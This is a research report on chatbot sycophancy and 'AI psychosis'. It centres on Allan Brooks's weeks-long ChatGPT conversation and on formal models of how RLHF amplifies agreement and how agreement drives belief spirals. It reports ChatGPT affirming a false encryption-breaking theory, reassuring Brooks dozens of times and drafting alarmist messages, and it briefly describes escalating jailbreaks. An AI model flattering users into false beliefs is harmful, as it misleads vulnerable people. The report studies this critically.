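# Why chatbots reinforce users' delusions: the evidence on training and product design

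## What the chatbots do, and the four suspected causes

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that write text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Since 2025 journalists, clinicians and lawyers have described a growing number of people who talked with a chatbot for days or weeks and became convinced of something false, such as that they had made a historic discovery, that the chatbot was conscious, or that the world was a simulation. In many of these conversations the chatbot agreed with the belief and added to it. Critics usually blame four things: training on users' approval, company decisions driven by usage metrics, memory that carries beliefs from one conversation to the next, and safety behaviour that weakens as a conversation gets longer. This report separates the question of what makes a model write such replies from the question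 of whether the replies change what a person believes.

### The case of Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from the outskirts of Toronto with no history of mental illness, gave The New York Times his entire chat history. DT Next also ran the Times story, under the title *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. On May 6, 2025, after his son showed him a video about the digits of pi, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number in simple terms. The conversation moved to physics, and when he said that current methods seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Eight hours after his first question, he asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT answered "not even remotely crazy".

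Over the next three weeks, Brooks and ChatGPT developed a theory that ChatGPT named "chronoarithmics", in which numbers "emerge" over time. ChatGPT told Brooks that the theory had cracked industry-standard encryption, urged him to warn the authorities, and drafted his messages to the US National Security Agency and others. When almost nobody answered, it told him that he was probably under surveillance. (The mathematician Terence Tao looked at the formulas and programs for the Times and was not persuaded.) Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. He spent about 300 hours on the conversation in 21 days and wrote about 90,000 words, while ChatGPT wrote at least a million. The episode ended when he described the theory to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at close to zero.

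Brooks was almost certainly talking to GPT-4o, which OpenAI first released in May 2024. The Times reporters do not name the model, but *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) does. Brooks's lawyers also name it in their lawsuit against OpenAI, the *Amended Complaint* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025), whose account of events consists of allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson referred only to "an earlier version of ChatGPT" (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). The name GPT-4o covers several successive models. OpenAI had withdrawn one of them, the sycophantic update of April 2025, about a week before Brooks asked about pi, so he was presumably talking to the version that OpenAI had restored.

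The evidence that memory was on for Brooks is indirect. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), free accounts had "saved memories" from September 2024, ChatGPT could also draw on all of a paying subscriber's past chats from April 10, 2025, and free accounts got a lighter version of that feature on June 3. The Times reporters date the chat-history feature to February, which conflicts with OpenAI's dates. An OpenAI help page from May 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), also limits free accounts to saved memories. Brooks began on the free version, reached its limits, and moved to the $20 monthly plan within the first week. So ChatGPT could at first carry over only saved notes about him, and for the remaining two weeks it could use everything he had written. Memory was on by default, and his lawyers allege that ChatGPT stored his interests and beliefs and shaped its replies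 around them.

All four suspected causes fit these facts. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran automatic labelling tools that OpenAI had published with the MIT Media Lab on a sample of 200 messages. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement", according to Zeff, as one would expect if training rewards agreement. Jared Moore, a Stanford computer scientist who read parts of the transcript for the Times, noticed its cliffhangers and false urgency, and thought they could come from tuning the product to keep people coming back. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, pointed to memory, because a new chat no longer starts from nothing, and to length, because she said longer exchanges are more likely to go wrong. Adler told Nolan that he suspected a complicated mix of product design, model tendencies, users' styles and company support.

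In a small experiment, the Times reporters also gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts from the transcript, each with fewer than 20 messages, and asked for the next reply. Both models answered much as ChatGPT had, whichever part of the conversation they were given. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and hadn't eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. This counts against blaming GPT-4o alone. Neither model had a stored memory of Brooks or hundreds of hours of chat to draw on, so such replies don't require either. But Gemini had dismissed the theory when Brooks laid it out in a single opening message. A short stretch of earlier agreement seems to have made the difference, though the wording of the question had also changed.

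### Delusions, spirals and the trouble with "AI psychosis"

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Psychiatrists use this definition but also criticize it. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, point out that it does not reliably distinguish delusions from religious experience, superstition or conspiracy thinking. Brooks is also hard to classify. He constantly doubted his theory and gave it up soon after another chatbot contradicted it, which does not fit the definition. But he had also spent three weeks explaining away his brother's alarm and the experts' silence.

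A chatbot reinforces a delusion when it affirms a false belief that a user holds against strong evidence, elaborates on it, or helps the user act on it. The term describes the chatbot's behavior, so using it doesn't require a diagnosis of the user. ChatGPT did all three with Brooks: it told him he was not delusional, invented new applications for the theory, and wrote the emails. In a delusional spiral, the user and chatbot strengthen each other's delusional statements over many turns. Stanford HAI's *AI’s Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them* reports that Stanford researchers describe the pattern similarly. A person offers a grandiose, paranoid or imaginary idea, and the model affirms it or helps build it up without the pushback that a friend or therapist would give.

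Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) give a narrower, mathematical definition of a spiral in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Let $H=0$ stand for the false state of affairs, and $p^{(t)}(H=0)$ for the user's confidence in it at round $t$ of the conversation. A spiral is a conversation in which that confidence rises with $t$. It is "catastrophic" if the confidence reaches $1-\varepsilon$ within $T$ rounds. In their simulations, they set $\varepsilon$ to 1% and $T$ to 100, so the user must become 99% sure of something false within 100 rounds. They picture this as the point where someone might act on the belief, for example by cancelling a vaccination. This definition concerns only the user's belief, which can't be read directly from a transcript, because what the user writes may express more or less confidence than they have.

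Newspapers mostly call the phenomenon "AI psychosis". Psychosis can include hallucinations, disorganized thought and speech, and a loss of ordinary functioning, as well as delusions. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, observe that the emerging cases are mostly delusions, often with grandiose or manic features, and typically without those other symptoms. They prefer "AI-associated delusions", which also leaves open whether the chatbot caused the belief. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, choose "AI delusions" because it names a symptom, whereas "psychosis" suggests a diagnosis.

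Nielsen and Osler go further and doubt that AI psychosis is a new disorder. One published definition includes any psychiatric symptom that starts or worsens after heavy chatbot use. They argue that an anxious person who worries more and sleeps worse would meet this definition without losing contact with reality. Delusions about the same subject can also occur in different illnesses. People with schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease can all be certain that their neighbours are spying on them, and these conditions may need different treatment. Presumably, people who are certain that their chatbot is alive can also have different illnesses.

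### How a company makes a chatbot

The first stage is pretraining. Engineers train a model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous body of books, articles and internet posts, until it can continue almost any kind of writing, from a proof to a spy thriller. At this stage, the model has no settled role as an assistant.

The later stages of training supply that role, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes them. Engineers first fine-tune the model on ideal replies written by people or by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals measure whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's rules, and whether users like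 it. The relative weights of the signals shape the model's behaviour, so adding a new signal can change behaviour that nobody meant to change.

Preference optimization trains a model to produce replies that people prefer or that a reward model scores highly. Engineers train the reward model to predict people's ratings, using human comparisons between replies, and then use its scores to train the chatbot. Approval signals are more direct feedback from ordinary users, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Critics blame both for sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Safety training teaches a model to refuse, correct or redirect in risky situations, such as when a user mentions suicide.

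Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automatic tests, has experts try the model by hand, and checks its safety. Finally, it runs an A/B test, giving the old and new versions to randomly chosen groups of users and comparing results such as thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Measures of use such as daily return, retention or conversation length are engagement metrics. They can influence which version the public gets even if no reward signal in training includes them.

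A released model stays the same while a person chats with it, but its context changes. The context is all the text the model reads when it writes a reply, including the conversation so far. Models pick up patterns from this text, which researchers call in-context learning, and so drift towards a user's vocabulary, tone and assumptions. Nicholls and colleagues note that the original ChatGPT could read about 3,000 words at once, and that some recent models can read more than a million tokens. GPT-4o's limit in the developer version was 128,000 tokens, or roughly 94,000 words, which is less than a tenth of Brooks's transcript.

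Anything that ChatGPT carried from Brooks's first week into his third therefore had to come from his own retelling or from persistent memory, a feature that stores information about a user and adds it to later conversations. ChatGPT's version combines saved memories, which are explicit notes that users can read and delete, with a chat-history feature that draws more broadly on past conversations.

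### The four causal claims

Critics most often blame training on user approval. First, they argue, users rate agreeable replies above disagreeable ones. Second, the model learns this preference in training, through a reward model or through clicks. Third, its habit of agreeing extends from ordinary matters, such as the merits of a user's poem, to delusions. Fourth, the user grows more convinced and writes messages that express more conviction, which gives the model more to agree with. Chandra and colleagues set out much of this argument in their introduction. The third step is easy to overlook, but a preference for flattery about poems need not produce a model that tells a sleepless man he has broken the world's encryption, particularly if other reward signals penalize falsehood.

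According to the engagement claim, product decisions are at fault. Flattery, cliffhangers and offers to continue bring people back, so managers see better numbers in an A/B test and ship the version that produced them. Deluded users get the same treatment, and the extra hours give their false beliefs more time to harden. Tech Justice Law Project alleges that by the end of the second week, ChatGPT was telling Brooks that a paid plan would "remove friction" and let them work "almost like lab partners". Andrea Vallone, a safety research lead at OpenAI, told the Times that the company optimizes for retention and wants people to return regularly, not to stay for hours. A company could sincerely pursue that goal and still choose a version that some people cannot stop using, since the same flattery might both bring people back and keep them there for hours.

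The third suspected cause is memory across conversations. On this account, the product stores a belief from one conversation ("the user has discovered a new mathematics") and inserts it into the next, where the model treats it as background fact from the first reply. The user, who may have opened the new chat to get a second opinion, takes the agreement as independent confirmation. OpenAI has acknowledged that user memory worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but says it has no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy.

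According to the long-context claim, a long conversation fills the model's context with the user's delusional statements and the model's own endorsements of them. In-context learning makes similar replies more likely, until this effect overrides the model's safety training. The user then gets the least resistance when most committed to the delusion. OpenAI acknowledges that its guardrails are less effective in longer conversations. Research on jailbreaks, which are deliberate attempts to get round a model's safeguards, also makes the mechanism plausible. Nicholls and colleagues describe attacks that escalate in small steps from harmless requests, and others that fill the context with examples of forbidden behaviour until the model copies it. Delusional conversations give the model much the same kind of text, though the users are almost certainly not attempting a jailbreak.

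These claims overlap, and all of them can be true. Memory matters partly because it adds to the context. If approval training has made a model agreeable, it will also produce more endorsements during a long conversation, which it will then copy.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence for any one link comes from changing a single factor while holding the rest fixed. Researchers can do this with a replay test, in which they give a model a fixed earlier conversation as if it were its own and score its next reply. Nicholls and colleagues gave five models the same test prompts after no earlier conversation, after 50 turns of a delusional dialogue improvised from scripted themes, and after all 116 turns, so that only the context differed between conditions. But a longer delusional history contains more delusion as well as more text, so attributing the effect to length alone would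 also require testing a long conversation about a mundane subject.

A second kind of evidence is a dose-response pattern, in which more of the supposed cause produces more of the effect. Chandra and colleagues test for one in their simulations by raising the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% in ten-point steps. They also compare the sycophantic chatbot with one that makes false statements at random, to separate the harm of agreement from the harm of error.

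Timing is weaker evidence, though it can rule out a cause, since a feature cannot cause a spiral that began before its launch. The Times reporters observed that accounts of delusional chats seemed to increase around the time ChatGPT gained its chat-history memory. By OpenAI's dates, that launch and the sycophantic update fell within about two weeks of each other in April 2025, so a rise that spring could be due to either. Correlations in chat logs are similarly ambiguous. Moore and colleagues found that declarations of romantic interest are more common in longer conversations, but they note that such messages could prolong a conversation or result from its length.

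Evidence about why chatbots give certain replies also doesn't show how those replies affect users' beliefs. A perfect replay test of GPT-4o could explain why it called Brooks sane, but finding out whether that reply strengthened his conviction would require studies of people.

### Rival explanations

Three other explanations could account for the same transcripts without any of the four causes:

- The model may be continuing a story. Pretraining includes thrillers, science fiction and film scripts, and Toner describes chatbots as "improv machines" that build on whatever scene is under way. In a plot about a lone genius, "go to bed and call a friend" is a poor next line. Moore likewise speculated that chatbots learned their narrative arcs from such material. If this were the whole explanation, a model with no approval training should spiral about as readily as one with plenty.

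- The model may fail to recognize that anything is wrong. Earlier tests that Nicholls and colleagues review suggest that models miss indirect warning signs more often than open statements of crisis. ChatGPT directed Brooks to professional help only after the illusion had broken and he had written that his mental health was "2000x worse". Adler's labelling exercise shows that software could have caught the constant agreement at the time, but the tools he used look for flattery, and spotting illness is a different task.

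- The user may have been vulnerable already. Delusions occur without chatbots, and some would have appeared anyway. Nicholls and colleagues list documented cases involving earlier psychotic or mood disorders, stimulant use, isolation and lost sleep, alongside people with no psychiatric history. Specialists disagree even about Brooks. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use significant. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without trouble, and his therapist did not consider him psychotic or clinically delusional. Vulnerability could explain why he believed ChatGPT, but it leaves ChatGPT's replies unexplained. Vasan, for her part, thought the chatbot had turned a "little spark" into a "full-blown fire".

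## Formal models: from approval to agreement, and from agreement to belief

In the case against approval training, ratings shape the chatbot during training, and the chatbot then influences the user in conversation. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a mathematical model of training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference optimization. Chandra and colleagues simulated the conversation. The two models do not overlap, because Shapira's ends when the chatbot produces a reply and Chandra's begins with a chatbot that is already sycophantic.

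### From reward to agreement

Write $\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$ before preference optimization. The prompt can include everything said so far in a conversation. Training tries to raise the reward $r(x,y)$ and charges a penalty for moving far from the base model. If an optimizer solved this problem perfectly, the trained model would be

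$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)},$$

where $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes and $Z_x(\beta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. So training multiplies the probability of each reply by a weight, $e^{\beta r}$, and then rescales. It changes the proportions of replies that the base model could already give.

Now let $A$ be 1 if a reply endorses a false belief that the user has expressed, and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues prove that

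$$\Pr_{\beta}(A=1)-\Pr_{\text{base}}(A=1)=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{base}}\!\left(A,\,e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z_x(\beta)}.$$

Sycophancy on a prompt therefore rises exactly when agreement covaries positively with the weight, meaning that agreeing replies have a higher average weight than the others. The same equation holds for any trait of a reply, such as its length or its number of exclamation marks, so by itself it gives no reason to expect RLHF to make models sycophantic. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also interprets the result to mean that whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on bias in the comparison data.

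Suppose that a base model agrees with some false belief 30% of the time, that $\beta=1$, and that every agreeing reply earns one reward unit more than every correcting reply. Training multiplies the weight of agreement by $e\approx2.72$, so the new rate is

$$\frac{0.3\,e}{0.3\,e+0.7}\approx 54\%.$$

If agreement receives one unit less reward, the rate falls to about 14%. The same training procedure, applied at the same strength, can make the model much more or much less sycophantic.

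The effect also depends on how often the base model agrees before training. If it agrees only 1% of the time, a one-unit advantage raises the rate to about 2.7%. Because agreement is a yes-or-no trait, the size of the shift includes the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the base rate of agreement. That factor is 0.21 when $p$ is 30% and about 0.01 when $p$ is 1%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification practically disappears when the base model is confident of its own answer whatever the user thinks. This is somewhat reassuring about outlandish beliefs, since a base model that almost never agrees that a recruiter has broken the world's encryption will still rarely agree after moderate approval training.

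There are two reasons not to rely on this too heavily. First, training multiplies the odds, so a large enough advantage overwhelms a low base rate. Starting from 1%, an advantage of three units raises the probability of agreement to about 17%, and five units raise it to 60%. Second, the base rate depends on the prompt, which includes the earlier conversation. Gemini, for example, dismissed Allan Brooks's theory at the start of a conversation but endorsed it after a stretch of agreement. This only illustrates the point, because Gemini had already been through training. But if a few friendly turns raise the base rate from 1% to 30%, the one-unit advantage that looked harmless produces agreement more than half the time.

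Stronger optimization can even reverse the direction in which sycophancy changes. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the rest, which are superb, score 5. At $\beta=0.2$, the agreeing replies have the higher average weight, so sycophancy increases. At $\beta=1$, the few superb corrections give corrections the higher average weight, so sycophancy decreases. Shapira and colleagues give a general version of this example, which shows that the average reward for each kind of reply reliably predicts the direction only when optimization is weak.

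### From ratings to reward

A reward model usually turns people's comparisons into scores through the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

$$P(y\succ y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}},$$

where $P(y\succ y')$ is the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$. A difference in reward is then the logarithm of the odds that one reply beats the other. The one-unit advantage in the example corresponds to raters who choose the agreeing reply in 73% of pairs. If they chose it in 60%, training at $\beta=1$ would raise agreement from 30% to about 39%.

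Only pairs that set an agreeing reply against a correcting one can make the reward model favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and raters who fit the formula, the average reward gap equals the average log-odds over these mixed pairs. That isn't the same as asking which kind of reply usually wins. Imagine that raters slightly prefer agreement in nine mixed pairs out of ten, choosing it 60% of the time, but that in the tenth pair the agreeing reply is so fawning that they reject it 99% of the time. Agreement still wins about 54% of comparisons overall. But the average log-odds is slightly negative, so the reward favours correction. A few emphatic rejections can outweigh a lot of mild approval. (When raters' choices do not fit the formula, the fitted rewards can point the wrong way, and the bias predicts the direction only if it is larger than the fitting error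 allows for.)

Collecting more ratings doesn't remove a bias that raters share. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue that random errors cancel out over many labels, but a persistent shift in raters' judgment caused by stress remains after averaging and can enter the reward model. They offer this as a hypothesis and have not measured the effect, but the statistical point also applies to a shared preference for answers that agree with the rater.

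Raters may prefer replies that agree with the user because they find them kinder or more supportive, even when they know the user is wrong. Or they may share the user's mistake and choose the reply they think is true. Neither reason favours one side of a debate. Raters can reward agreement with a user who thinks a policy is a disaster and with another who thinks it is a triumph, so the reward model can learn to score agreement highly even from a dataset that contains both sides.

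Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models will be more sycophantic when the people who wrote the prompts also rate the replies than when independent people do. A rater who is also the user has the same misconception as the user. Their paper doesn't test this conjecture, and nobody else has tested it with their method. Thumbs-up clicks come from the user who wrote the prompt, whereas a hired rater reading Brooks's chat would probably not have believed in chronoarithmics. If the conjecture is right, clicks are a worse source of training data than paid comparisons when the user holds a delusion.

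### What public reward models favour

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often real reward models favour agreement. They used questions about trivia and common misconceptions in which a user leans towards a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing replies by instructing a model to support the user's view, and 64 correcting replies by instructing it to put factual accuracy first. They then scored the replies with public reward models.

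On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. This happened slightly more often when the user pushed back with "Are you sure?" than when the user tentatively suggested an answer. The share was similar for three reward models ranging in size from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

On the remaining 60–70% of prompts, correction scored higher. By the paper's theorem, gentle optimization against these reward models would make a chatbot less sycophantic on most of the questions. It could still become more sycophantic on average, because the share of prompts doesn't measure the size of the score gaps, and a few large gaps in favour of agreement could outweigh many small ones in favour of correction. But the result fits poorly with the popular idea that human feedback consistently rewards agreement.

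It also has some weaknesses as evidence about delusions. The questions are mostly about ordinary facts, and at least one ("What is your favorite color?") has no factual answer. The agreeing and correcting replies came from different instructions, so they may differ in tone, length or confidence, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may have been responding to these differences. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such an effect in *One Bias After Another*: reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer came with an expression of uncertainty.

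The three reward models are also small and fairly old, and companies often use much larger private ones. But newer models still seem to have the problem. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard ranking, and still found sycophancy. They could reduce the biases about length and uncertainty by removing a single direction from the model's internal activity, but this did not fix sycophancy, which suggests that sycophancy has no simple representation inside the model.

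To test whether a reward gap predicts behaviour, Shapira and colleagues used best-of-$N$ selection. A model writes $N$ replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Raising $N$ has much the same effect as training harder, without any training. It made the selected replies more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher in the earlier measurement, and less sycophantic on those where correction had scored higher.

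This result is partly built in, because the same reward model divided the prompts and then picked the winning replies. It is still informative in two ways. The candidate replies came from a different model than the one used to measure the gap, so the gap wasn't a quirk of one model's writing. The average gap also correctly predicted what happened among the highest-scoring replies, which doesn't follow from the theory alone. Shapira and colleagues also report that a version of the same model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than the version without it, but they compared only one pair of models. The next section covers experiments that train models for this purpose.

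The theory also suggests a remedy, subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising above the base model's level. In the example above, it is exactly one reward unit, which brings the rate back from 54% to 30%. But applying the penalty requires software that can tell when a user is wrong and when a reply agrees, even if only by hinting or leaving things out. Shapira and colleagues have not tested the remedy in training.

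### From agreement to belief

Chandra and colleagues start with a user who is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In their simulations the true answer is that they are, and the user starts at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states a view, drawn at random from her current beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she speaks up for their safety 70% of the time.
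2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts. Any one fact points to the right answer with a probability of 60% and to the wrong one with a probability of 40%. (A true report of a severe allergic reaction would point to the wrong one.)
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim best supports the view that the user has just stated, even if the claim is false.
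4. The user revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule and begins the next round.

She is an "ideal Bayesian", meaning that she revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. In the basic version she is also naive, because she assumes that every reply is impartial. Each reply then multiplies or divides her odds on the falsehood by 1.5. Starting from even odds, she becomes 99% sure of the falsehood once the replies supporting it outnumber the others by 12.

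Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each rate of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, very few users became 99% sure of the falsehood, and those who did had met an unlucky run of facts. With a chatbot that was always sycophantic, half of them did. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, the share was significantly above the impartial baseline. They show the values in between as a curve, but their settings are simple enough to work out approximate figures directly:

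| Share of replies that are sycophantic | Naive users who become 99% sure of the falsehood |
|---|---|
| 0% | under 1% |
| 10% | 2–3% |
| 30% | about 16% |
| 50% | about 31% |
| 70% | about 40% |
| 100% | 50% |

The chatbot backs whatever the user has just said and isn't designed to persuade her of anything in particular. She spirals because leaning slightly towards the falsehood makes her voice it more often, so she hears more in its favour and leans further. When half the replies are sycophantic, the tipping point is where she gives the truth a 40% chance. The next reply is more likely to help her than to mislead her if she is above that point, and more likely to mislead her if she is below it. If fewer than one reply in six is sycophantic, there is no tipping point, and even a user convinced of the falsehood tends to drift back towards the truth, so she can spiral only through bad luck.

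The comparison chatbot, which made up claims at random, also misled some users, but significantly fewer at every rate. The paper's settings imply that, at a rate of 50%, random fabrication leaves about 5% of naive users 99% confident in the falsehood, compared with 31% for sycophancy. Within the model, this is good evidence that most of the damage comes from the chatbot agreeing with the user.

### Truthful chatbots and forewarned users

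Chandra and colleagues found in simulations that preventing a chatbot from saying false things reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them. The simulated chatbot reported only facts but, when it was sycophantic, chose the one that best suited the user.

Only 40% of facts point the wrong way, but a chatbot with two facts to choose from will find at least one that does 64% of the time. The user treats the fact she receives as random because she doesn't know the chatbot selected it. Someone who hears only about real allergic reactions will end up badly wrong about vaccines if she believes she is hearing a fair sample. When both facts support the truth, however, the chatbot can't use either to endorse a false belief. Their settings imply that a truth-only chatbot which flatters at every opportunity takes about 15% of naive users to the 99% mark, compared with 50% for one that can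 lie.

A second remedy is to warn the user that the chatbot may be sycophantic, without telling her how often. She first treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then learns about both the vaccines and the chatbot from each reply. On average she estimates the rate quite well. When the rate is high, she learns to ignore the chatbot and her belief about the vaccines stays near 50%, so she avoids the delusion but never learns the truth.

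Even so, some warned users become sure of the falsehood. Their share was significantly above the impartial baseline when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, and it declined from 60% onwards because constant flattery is easy to spot. In the middle range, a run of agreeable replies could plausibly mean either that the chatbot is flattering the user or that she is right. She has to give some weight to each explanation, and occasionally she gives too much to the second. Chandra and colleagues compare this to Bayesian persuasion, a result in economics in which a prosecutor can secure more convictions even though the judge fully understands the prosecutor's strategy.

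When the remedies were combined, the truth-only chatbot caused *more* spirals among warned users than the one that could lie, and the rate stayed above the baseline whenever at least 20% of replies were sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truth is harder to detect. A chatbot that can lie agrees in every sycophantic reply, which makes its sycophancy easier to notice, while a truth-only chatbot sometimes has to disagree.

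PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out that the vertical axis stops at 1.5% on the chart for warned users but runs to 60% on the one for naive users. The figures for warned users are so low because a reasoner who understands the chatbot correctly, and is 99% sure of something, must be right about 99% of the time across the situations she considers possible. So, averaged over all the rates of sycophancy she allows for, no more than about 1% of warned users can ever reach 99% confidence in the falsehood.

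The large effect depends on a user who reasons perfectly from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial, so the title's claim that sycophantic chatbots cause spirals "even in ideal Bayesians" needs careful reading. When she drops that assumption, nearly all of the effect disappears. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates still matter at scale, quoting the remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. They also note that Brooks kept spiralling even after he came to suspect his chatbot of flattery. His case suggests that real people may not use a warning as well as the simulated user does.

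### How much depends on the assumptions

Shapira's theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and an optimizer that finds the best possible policy, and real training has neither. Reward models also make errors on data unlike what they were trained on, and training can exploit those errors in ways unrelated to raters' preferences. The best-of-$N$ version doesn't depend on idealized training, because its formula describes the selection procedure exactly. There is therefore little reason to doubt the basic mechanism, which is that selecting responses by a score that favours agreement produces more agreement.

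A harder problem is that the theorem applies to the total reward, and approval is only one of several reward signals used to train a commercial chatbot. If approval adds 1 unit for agreeing with a falsehood and a correctness signal subtracts 1.5, agreement falls from 30% to about 21%, even though the raters favor it. Whether approval training made a particular chatbot sycophantic therefore depends on the weight given to each signal, which companies don't publish.

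Chandra's model simplifies the user's side, and its restriction to a single yes-or-no question turns out to matter least. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, allow any number of hypotheses. Their user names the one she currently favours, and the chatbot supplies examples that would be typical if it were true. She takes these for a fair sample of the world and grows more and more certain. But averaged over many such users, the probability of settling on each hypothesis stays exactly what it was before the chatbot said anything. Flattery turns hunches into convictions without making them any more or less accurate. (They also tested the prediction on 557 people, with results that belong with the other experiments on human participants.)

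This limits what either Bayesian model can explain about outlandish beliefs. In Chandra's simulations, half the users end up deluded partly because they all start out 50% confident in the false belief, and fewer do if they start with more confidence in the truth. Few people start out thinking there is a 50% chance that they live in a simulation. In Shapira's model, a low base rate of agreement likewise kept amplification small. Real spirals seem to reach outlandish beliefs gradually. Brooks started with a question about pi, and each later step was only slightly less plausible than the one before. Neither model represents this, because in both the belief in question stays the same throughout.

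The models also don't represent a chatbot that invents things, as ChatGPT did for Brooks. In Shapira's model a reply either agrees or doesn't, and in Chandra's it reports one of two facts. A chatbot that contributes new delusional material could plausibly do more harm than one that only agrees, but these models can't be used to estimate how much more.

Assuming a fixed rate of sycophancy probably understates the danger. In a model by Gallacher, which *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) summarizes, the chatbot becomes more sycophantic as the user becomes more satisfied, and spirals develop faster. Real conversations provide some support for a loop of this general kind. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) found that a model in which the user and chatbot influence each other fits chat logs better than one in which only the user influences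 the chatbot.

Leaving out other sources of information has the opposite effect. Chandra's user hears from nobody but the chatbot for 100 rounds. The same three researchers relax this in an earlier paper, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*. They track $L$, the log-odds that the user gives to the delusional view, which in the simplest case changes as

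$$\frac{dL}{dt}=aL-2\rho\sinh L-k\mu.$$

The first term is feedback. Its strength, $a$, is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's fondness for flattery, so it is zero if either is zero. The second term is the user's tendency to return to the middle. The third is evidence, where $\mu$ is how authentic the sources are and $k$ is how much weight the user gives them. Without evidence, the user stays near the middle as long as $a<2\rho$. Above that, the middle becomes unstable and the user ends up firmly convinced one way or the other. Strong enough evidence can then move the user from the delusional state back to the accurate one.

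In this model, though, the evidence consists of sources that the chatbot retrieves. If it picks sources that match the user's view, the third term changes sign and adds to the feedback, as happens with Chandra's flattering chatbot that states only truths. The later paper simulates a network of 1,000 people, in which a small number of well-connected members who learn the truth can pull the rest out of a shared delusion. Without those members, the network stays deluded. Both results follow from equations that the researchers chose, with no data on how much attention a person in a spiral pays to anyone else. Brooks, for example, discounted the people around him but was persuaded by another chatbot.

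The model makes a related simplification by treating every reply as new, independent evidence. This is reasonable in the simulation, where the chatbot looks up new facts in each round. But a real chatbot that praises the same theory a hundred times is mostly repeating one opinion, and an ideal reasoner who knew this would barely change their belief after the first few replies. If people do treat each repetition as new confirmation, they are making a mistake that the model doesn't explain.

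The simulation's results depend most on the rate of sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues suggest that it is between 50% and 70% in leading models, citing 2025 measurements by Fanous and colleagues. According to Batista and Griffiths, that study found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but models went from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. Neither figure measures exactly what the rate in the simulation represents. With Chandra's settings, a rate of 58.2% implies that about 35% of naive users become 99% sure of the falsehood, and a rate of 14.7% implies about 5%. Both results are well above the baseline of under 1%, so sycophancy increases spiralling in the simulation at either rate. But the size of the increase is uncertain, and the strength of each piece of evidence and the length of the conversation were also arbitrary choices, so the simulation can't be used to estimate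 how many real users spiral.

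## Experiments that train models on approval or warmth

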